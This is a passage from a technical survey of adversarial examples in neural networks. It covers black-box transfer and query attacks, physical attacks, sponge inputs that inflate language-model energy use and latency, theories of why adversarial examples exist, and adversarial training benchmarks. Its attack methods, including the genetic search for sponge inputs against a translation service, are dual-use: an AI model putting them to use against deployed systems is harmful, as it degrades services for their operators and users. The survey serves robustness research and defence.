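Woodruff and Zhou compare attacks that use a model's weights to attacks by their white-box adversary. Programs can often defeat weaker adversaries by keeping a secret, such as a hash seed. Keeping a model's weights secret helps much less, because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, which researchers call transfer.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained 12 networks on the same digits, each with a different random seed, and combined their answers. The combined classifier had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples made to fool the whole group, and 87.9% on examples made to fool just one member. Models with different designs also often make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an image made to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

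An attacker without the weights can therefore train a substitute model and attack that. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who collects similar data, labels it with the real classifier where possible, and trains the substitute on those labels.

An attacker can also use queries to estimate the gradient directly. If a service reports its confidence, the attacker can change one pixel slightly and see how the confidence changes. Estimating a single gradient this way for a 10,000-pixel image takes about 10,000 queries. A limit on queries would make this attack harder, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who has already built adversarial examples on a substitute model.

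### Glasses, stop signs and realistic attackers

Adversarial examples can also be physical objects. Slides by Biggio show a 2016 experiment by Sharif and colleagues, who made eyeglass frames with a carefully chosen pattern. When a 41-year-old man wore them, a face-recognition network identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich. The pattern on such an object is easy to see, and it has to keep working as the light, distance and camera angle change.

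Researchers have put stickers on stop signs to fool the vision systems of self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would do this, since knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them down.

This is part of their wider objection to research on small changes. Well over fifty papers on defences, they found, assumed that the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it only within a small distance. They looked for real situations with various degrees of freedom for the attacker:

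| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Getting one of several banned people past cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam or malware |
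| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

An attacker may prefer a change that is hard to notice, but will use a visible one if it works. People who watch an illegal stream, for example, don't mind if the picture has an odd border.

The usual measures of distance are also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, yet it is a large change by any of these measures because every edge moves. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the defended model's accuracy fell to zero, although the digits were still readable. Drawing random lines across the images also fooled the model. This attack used no information about the model and needed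 a median of six queries.

The simplest attack is to keep submitting new, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Against a model with 95% clean accuracy, this takes about 20 attempts on average. If a defence against small changes lowers clean accuracy to 90%, the average falls to about ten. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a loss of clean accuracy should count as a loss of security unless someone shows otherwise.

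Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, separately argues that errors on ordinary test inputs matter in proportion to how often they occur, but that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The images that the one-step attack produces are a tiny share of all images, and almost every undefended model fails on them.

Small changes were also practical to study because measuring errors requires correct labels, and nobody can label every possible image. A small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so a program can test millions of new images without asking a person to label them. Goodfellow and colleagues intended the study of small changes as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions had not carried over by 2018. The objection is strongest against claims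 that a defence makes a real system secure. It does not affect the finding that a model with high test accuracy can still fail on images very close to the test images.

### Inputs that cost more to compute

Unlike a standard image network, a language model can do very different amounts of computation on inputs of the same length. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for inputs that maximise a network's energy use or running time instead of its error. Such inputs are close counterparts of the lists that slow down quicksort and the keys that cause many collisions in a hash table.

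A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed dictionary. Common words take one token, while unfamiliar strings are split into many. In one of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, and the same word with one letter mistyped becomes seven. A translation model then writes its output one token at a time, running part of the network again for each. The amount of computation depends on the number of both input and output tokens, and changing the input can increase both without adding characters.

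"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" describes a genetic algorithm for finding inputs that make a model use more time or energy. The algorithm starts with a pool of random texts, keeps the tenth that use the most, recombines and alters them, and repeats. It needs only a measurement of time or energy, not a gradient. For one English-to-German translator running on a graphics processor, ordinary inputs of length 15 used about 28 joules, random strings 38, and sponge examples 875, which is 31 times as much as ordinary inputs. On a short classification task, the increase was only 11% because that model doesn't generate a long output.

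Random text was a more effective attack here than random noise is against an image classifier. On a task about what pronouns refer to, random strings of length 50 used 13.5 times as much energy as ordinary text, and sponge examples used 26.6 times as much. The dictionary of tokens is based on regularities in ordinary language, so typical text takes less energy to process, much as typical files compress well.

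Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing anything about its internals. Inputs of 50 characters raised its response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some produced translations thousands of characters long. They suspected that the service stored earlier results. If so, the 1-millisecond baseline may have been unusually low, and the 6,000-fold increase correspondingly large.

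Sponge examples transferred less well than misclassified images do. Inputs built for one translator increased energy use and running time 26- to 43-fold on that translator, across several kinds of hardware, but only 1.6- to 3.3-fold on three others.

Energy attacks had a smaller effect on image networks than on language models. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an attacker can raise energy use by choosing an image that produces fewer zeros. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends such attacks to spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. It also describes related work in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the weights so that ordinary inputs take more energy to process.

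*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, finds that these attacks have steadily become more effective. It also notes that a search relying only on queries can take prohibitively long, partly because the target gets slower as the search succeeds.

Reasoning models are designed to vary the amount of computation they use between inputs more than earlier models did. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps depends on the question. If one question leads a model to write 500 tokens and another of the same length leads it to write 20,000, the second needs 40 times as many output steps.

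Shumailov and colleagues propose limiting the resources each input can use, with the limit based on a worst-case analysis. Introsort can switch to heapsort when it reaches its limit, but a language model has no equivalent fallback, so a strict limit will also cut off some legitimate requests that need a long answer.

### Current image, multimodal and language models

Larger models and far more training data have not removed the problem. *T-VSS* (2026) describes vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, as highly vulnerable to small changes in the picture, even though they do well on tasks they were never specifically trained for. Known attacks include universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to many different pictures. An attacker can compute such a pattern once and reuse it, like a list of colliding keys. *Adversarial Robustness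 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) also treats robustness as a particular concern for these models and discusses the threat of attacks that transfer between models.

An image can be difficult for a model even if nobody has altered its pixels. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on classification, marking out objects and answering questions about pictures, using what it calls natural adversarial scenarios. It concluded that the parts of these models that process images still need defences that adapt and generalise better. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' objection, since protection against changes of 0.01 per pixel does not guarantee that a model will handle an unusual photograph correctly.

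Small changes are harder to define for text than for images. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but has no comparable way to adjust a word, and replacing one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence. Many requests to a language model also have no single correct answer, so researchers have to decide what counts as a failure before they can measure a worst case.

Deliberately chosen inputs still make language models give wrong answers or break their developers' rules. The writer Gwern's *‘adversarial examples’ directory* lists dozens of papers and reports on such failures, many from 2025 and 2026. One, by Rajeev and colleagues in 2025, concerns text that confuses reasoning models whatever question it accompanies. Another, by Panfilov and colleagues in 2026, reports that automated AI research has discovered attack algorithms better than the previous best.

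## Explanations of why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why attacks on classifiers work. Almost every classifier makes some mistakes, so a good explanation also has to account for why these mistakes lie so close to correctly classified images, why a single gradient step often finds them, and why one altered image can fool several separately trained networks.

### Near-linear behaviour

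Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks fail on adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. If so, one gradient step should usually fool a network, and it often does. Models trained on the same task should also make the same mistakes if they learn similar weights.

High dimension alone doesn't make a linear model fragile, though. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, the worst small change moved a score of 5 by 10. If the image is enlarged so that each pixel becomes four identical ones with the same weight, the worst change moves the score by 40, but the image's own score also rises to 20, so the attacker gains nothing. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the formal argument for the linear explanation unconvincing and describes classes of images on which linear models don't suffer from adversarial examples.

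The alternative explanation in that paper assumes that real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate two classes correctly on the sheet while lying almost flat against it, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. A linear classifier with a strong penalty on large weights compares an image with the average of each class, which keeps this tilt small. With a weak penalty, the boundary tilts further to fit quirks of the training data, and strong adversarial examples appear.

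*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation, which attributes adversarial examples to networks being nearly linear. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions, and their slope changes only at the borders. If near-linearity were the cause, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they did not, and that the path in the attack direction had significantly more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result rules out the literal version, but a network can still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many borders if its slope changes little at each one.

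Adversarial examples also occur in networks with random weights. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient finds one with high probability, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies convolutional networks, a standard design for images. A random network has learned nothing from data, so adversarial examples can arise without learned features. Trained networks may have additional weaknesses.

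### The distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a more ordinary failure, which is that networks misclassify some images with random noise added. Suppose the noise adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s to each of an image's n values. If the classifier is linear, its boundary is flat, and only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can push the image across. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation s, however large n is. If a share μ of the noisy copies ends up on the wrong side, then

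distance to the nearest error = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1%, the distance is 2.33s. The noise as a whole has a length of about s√n, which is 388s for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with 150,528 values. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though 99% of those copies cause no trouble.

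Networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. For example, at a noise level of s = 0.08, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found one at only 0.024.

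They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all sets that contain a given share of a normal distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the least probability within any given distance of it. So if any classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies, at least half of those copies are within 2.33s of an error, whatever the shape of its boundary. This guarantee covers only the noisy copies, but for the clean image, the 2.33s figure depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

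Extending the theorem to ordinary test images requires assumptions about the data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that most such results assume that each class has a concentrated distribution, such as a high-dimensional normal distribution, and that the classifier makes some errors on clean images. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies an idealised case in which the data lies on spheres and the only way to make adversarial examples rarer is to reduce ordinary test error. The paper adds that real data may behave differently, since training on adversarial examples had already made networks more robust without lowering their ordinary error.

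Real photographs seem to break the theorems' assumptions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that image classes are too strongly localised for the theorems to apply, but that networks still became more fragile as resolution rose. On one data set, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a network fell about 15-fold as image size rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or something specific to neural networks.

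As the noise account predicted, training on noisy images moved errors further from the clean image, and training on adversarial examples made networks better at handling noise. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* points out that isoperimetry can't explain why the nearby errors are so easy to find. Proving that an error exists within 2.33s doesn't prove that one gradient step will lead to it.

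### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different geometric explanation. They look at the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy using the participation ratio

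(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the variation is spread equally over ten directions, the ratio is 10.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. The ratio was about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class. A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every point, so any photograph of a dog should have a "cat" input nearby. The result was similar for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The set of images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" was no larger than the set it matched to a string of gibberish.

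If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional classes, and random images should lie further from them. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns across 18 networks. The most robust network reached about 71% robust accuracy. The lowest average ratios were around 250, still far above the figure for photographs.

The two measurements aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network becomes confident after a very small change, the sample is still mostly noise and the estimated dimension is high. A short distance to the class can therefore raise the estimated dimension, as well as result from a high dimension. An experiment that reduced the dimension directly and then measured robustness would be more convincing than a correlation across networks.

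### Useful patterns that people can't see

Unlike the accounts so far, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that an adversarial change often has a real connection with the wrong label. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and a network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern without visibly changing the photograph.

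They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed change:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is what they call non-robust.

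In their main experiment, they made a small adversarial change to a photograph of, say, a dog, so that an ordinary network called it a cat. The altered image still looked like a dog, but they labeled it "cat" in a new training set. They built whole training sets this way, trained new networks on them in the ordinary way, and tested those networks on clean images with the correct labels. The new labels were random in one version and depended on the original labels in the other, so that every dog became a cat, for example. In the second version, anything a network learned from the visible animals would lead it to the wrong answer on the test.

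| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label set by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes, and 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks scored far above that, even though the labels on their adversarially changed training images looked wrong to a person. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

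Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training image to keep only the features that an already robust network responded to. Ordinary training on these images produced networks with considerable robust accuracy on the original test images, which suggests that robustness depends on the training data as well as the training method.

This account explains transfer especially well. Networks trained on similar photographs should pick up the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns should fool them all. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from the images were also the ones the original attack fooled most often.

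Preetum Nakkiran's reply limited the claim more than any other published reply. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit a flaw in one particular network. They do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and say that their own experiments don't exclude other causes. Gabriel Goh found that the altered images might contain traces of robust features that match the new labels, which could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. Such traces can't easily account for the 43.7% accuracy, because the robust features in that experiment indicate the wrong label.

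*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes up Nakkiran's point and separates adversarial examples that manipulate fragile features from those it calls adversarial bugs. It uses adversarial bugs to explain why networks trained on "robust" data sets remain less robust than networks trained on adversarial examples. The "robust" data sets have the fragile features removed, but a network can still acquire flaws in other ways.

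### Too few examples

In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more training data than ordinary learning. Their model has two classes of images. Each image is random noise added to a fixed pattern for one class, or to the negative of that pattern for the other.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the pattern is +1 or −1 at each pixel, and the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 5. A learner can use a single labelled example as a template, multiply each new image by it pixel by pixel, and add up the products. For an image of the same class, the total is about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. Zero is nearly four standard deviations below that average, so one example is enough for an error rate well under 0.1%.

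An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.25 can lower the total by 0.25 times the sum of the template's absolute values. That sum is about 40,700, mostly because of noise in the template, so the attack lowers the total by about 10,200 and more than half of all images get the wrong label. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the template, so the attack lowers the total by only about 5,400 and robust error falls below 1%.

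In this model, ordinary learning needs only one example however many pixels the images have, even if the noise grows with the fourth root of the number of pixels. The number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. If this explanation is right, robust accuracy should be much higher on training images than on new ones. This was the case on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on adversarial examples could reach nearly perfect robust accuracy on the training images but only about 50% on the test images.

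The extra data isn't always necessary. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every pixel is either +1 or −1, and rounding the pixels before classifying the image removes small changes, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. More data isn't always sufficient either. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two normally distributed classes and found that the maximum-likelihood model from ordinary training is vulnerable even when it matches the true distribution exactly. Unlimited data wouldn't help there, because the training objective doesn't include robustness.

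### A robust classifier that is hard to find

In 2018, Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn proposed that models may be vulnerable to adversarial examples because no practical algorithm can find a robust classifier, even when one exists and the data is enough to identify it. They showed that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples, so a shortage of data would not be the main obstacle.

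They then constructed a task that is easy to learn accurately but hard to learn robustly. One coordinate of each input reveals the label, but so faintly that a small change erases it. The other coordinates encode the same label strongly along a single hidden direction, while in every other direction the two classes look like identical random noise. A simple linear classifier can use the faint coordinate to get high clean accuracy. A robust classifier has to find the hidden direction, and they proved that this takes exponential effort for any statistical query algorithm, which learns only from estimated averages over the data. Many standard learning methods work this way. In a follow-up paper, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, with Yin Tat Lee, replaced the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption.

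This resembles the difference between worst-case and average-case hardness. The proof shows that some tasks behave this way, but the task it uses is artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is similar. Photographs weren't designed to hide anything, and people recognise them without trouble. Ilyas and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find a fairly robust classifier when the images are rebuilt without the misleading patterns. But they needed a robust network to rebuild the images, so this doesn't show that a robust classifier is easy to find from scratch.

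### Features that share directions

A network may need to represent more features than it has numbers to store them in. It can store each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values and let the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together so that their overlaps add up, much as small changes to pixels do in a linear model.

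For example, suppose a network receives evidence for four classes but has only two internal numbers to represent it. It stores classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions along one axis, and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions along the other. The score for class 1 is the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3, and the score for class 2 is the evidence for class 2 minus the evidence for class 4.

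| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Score before the attack | 1.00 | 0.70 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Score after the attack | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.82 | −0.88 |

Changing each input by 0.09 makes the network choose class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. With four internal numbers, the network could use the evidence itself as the score and would still choose class 1.

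Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on this kind of task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. If vᵢ is the direction for input i, and w₁ and w₂ are the directions the network uses to score the original and target classes, the best change to input i is proportional to vᵢ · (w₂ − w₁). The changes that projected gradient descent found matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the network had as many internal numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

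This account also explains why attacks transfer between separately trained networks: the networks arrange their features in similar ways. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers whose second-to-last layer had to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes with only a few numbers. With two numbers, the overlaps between classes predicted the attack's effects on uninvolved classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was 0.16. The two-number bottleneck also cut accuracy on clean images from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the clearest evidence comes from networks too inaccurate for practical use. In networks without a bottleneck,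 a stronger penalty on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks that used superposition to store 100 features in 20 numbers, and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They also studied ResNet18, a standard image network, using a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that tries to reconstruct the first one's internal values from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust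 versions of ResNet18, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last stage of the network, adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. But Gorton and Lewis couldn't test whether superposition causes the vulnerability in ResNet18, because they had no way to change it there.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly activity was spread among them:

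effective features = e^H, where H = −(sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, so four features count as 4 if they are equally active, but as little more than 1 if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training made the networks more robust and increased the number of effective features by up to a factor of two. On tasks with ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Networks with spare capacity apparently use it for additional features that help them resist attacks.

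The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Gorton and Lewis tested a small network on ImageNet, a hard task with 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues' pattern predicts a reduction in that case. The doubling on easy tasks refutes the claim that robustness always requires less superposition, but it doesn't show that overlaps are harmless, because a network could add features and still rearrange them so that the dangerous overlaps shrink.

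Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition with Ilyas and colleagues' fragile features. In a toy data set with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting tested. The set-up makes this result hard to avoid. The strong features reach values of up to 6 and the weak ones only 0.2, while the attacker can change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, or about 1 when a tenth of the features are active. In that case, the attacker can change a weak feature by five times its largest possible value, so a network gains little by keeping it.

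### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Networks defended against adversarial examples are usually less accurate on unmodified inputs than undefended ones. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave an example in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and many other features that are each weakly correlated with the label.

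Suppose that there are 10,000 faint features, with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature survives this attack easily, so a classifier that uses it alone has a clean and a robust accuracy of 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that nothing else can get the best of both. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

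robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The proof depends on this input distribution. Ilyas and colleagues describe a very similar distribution for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier on it, and only robust training produces one that is both accurate and robust. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in real data. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, while the usual limit on an attack is 8/255, or about 0.03. Altering two images from different classes within that limit cannot make them identical, so a classifier could in principle label every training image and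 its altered copies correctly. This shows only that such a classifier exists for the images in the data set, and finding one may take more data or computing time than anyone has.

Ford and colleagues add that robust training can lower accuracy on clean images and raise it on noisy ones. A network that scores lower on clean test images may therefore make fewer mistakes on users' blurred or grainy photographs.

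### What human vision shows

People are the best evidence that high accuracy and robustness can go together, since they recognise photographs well and don't notice most adversarial changes. Ilyas and colleagues argue that "fragile" features are fragile by a human standard, because the perturbation set reflects what people can't see. For a network trained only for accuracy, such a feature is as useful a signal as the shape of an animal's ear.

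Human and machine vision overlap somewhat, though. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they chose correctly at a rate well above chance. This shows that people can see some of the patterns, but predicting a computer's mistake doesn't mean they would make it themselves. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues flashed images for a fraction of a second and found that changes designed to fool many networks also influenced people's own answers. With more time to look, people may be correcting errors that a network makes in its single pass.

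Salvatore and colleagues' most robust networks also somewhat resemble human vision. Starting from noise, these networks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for their lowest-dimensional classes, while ordinary networks produced what looked like static. This fits the group's geometric account, but it also fits Ilyas and colleagues' view, since a network that can't use faint patterns has to rely on shapes that people see too.

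### Separating the explanations

Several of these accounts describe the same event at different levels. In the linear explanation, small effects add up, and Ford and colleagues' formula gives how close the boundary must then be. Fragile features and superposition can each explain which small effects a network is sensitive to. Nakkiran's examples and the results on random networks rule out fragile features as the only cause. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that superposition is the only cause either.

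Researchers disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it depends on the data and the perturbation set, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how a network stores it. To test this, researchers could train realistic networks on the same images, change only the amount of superposition, and compare their robust accuracy under strong attacks at equal clean accuracy. Bereska and colleagues suggest limiting superposition through the network's design. If robust accuracy rises substantially as superposition falls, storage matters. If it doesn't, researchers could repeat Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment with adversarial images made against the low-superposition networks. If new networks trained on those images learn to classify clean photographs, that would be good evidence that the weakness comes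 from the data.

A network that robustly memorises its training images could fail on new ones because of either a shortage of data or computational limits, and telling these apart needs a different test. Researchers could train networks on computer-generated images, which would give them as many correctly labelled examples as they liked. As they added examples, robust accuracy on new images should keep rising towards the best possible value if data is the obstacle, but stall for every practical method if the obstacle is computation. A stall would be harder to interpret than a rise, since someone might still invent a better method.

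## Defences for neural networks and what they guarantee

Engineers can try to remove adversarial examples without knowing why they exist. The most direct method, adversarial training, attacks a network during training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly.

### Training on attacked images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimax problem:

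min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. The inner part is an attack, which looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most on one image. The outer part looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

Training alternates between attacking the network and updating its weights. For each batch of images, the program runs projected gradient descent from a random starting point, then makes an ordinary training update on the attacked images with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for a smooth loss, because the gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The program can therefore treat the perturbation δ as fixed while it adjusts the weights. Real networks aren't smooth and the attack finds δ only approximately, but the worst-case loss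 still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack used in training took seven gradient steps of size 2. The large network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% after one gradient step, 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after 20.

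An inner attack that takes less computation doesn't work at this size of change. Networks trained on one-step attacks learned to resist the images those attacks produce but remained defenceless against attacks with several steps. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the strong attack, the networks gave the same label to every image.

The repeated attacks add a lot of computation to training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

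Adversarial training would give a guarantee on the training images if the inner attack always found the change that most increases the loss. It does for a linear classifier, but for a deep network, gradient descent may miss that change. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images and found similar final losses. This is good evidence that gradient attacks won't do much better, but they acknowledged that isolated worse points could still exist. On handwritten digits, more steps and 20 restarts lowered their network's measured accuracy under attack from 93.2% to 89.3%. Even finding the worst change for every training image would not guarantee robustness on new images, where accuracy under attack can be far lower.

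### Robust accuracy since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses only queries. These are its best entries by year for CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 8/255:

| Year | Main ingredients | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled data | 89.69% | 59.53% |
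| 2020 | Extra data and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Extra data and new ways of varying the images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

On ImageNet, perturbations are usually limited to 4/255. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported a record 38.61% robust accuracy, with 74.36% clean accuracy. By 2024, the top RobustBench entry had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images, but RobustBench doesn't list that network.

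Bunzel mainly examines the loss of clean accuracy, which papers on defences rarely measure against the best undefended networks. On ImageNet, defended networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10 the average loss was 7.6 points, although more than half of those comparisons used an ordinary network of a similar design, not the same one. The 2024 record holder makes about 12 times as many mistakes on unmodified photographs as the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which is 99.5% accurate.

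### How far more computing power would go

The 2024 record came from Bartoldson and colleagues' study of how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted formulas that predict the loss. With perfect synthetic images, one of these is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

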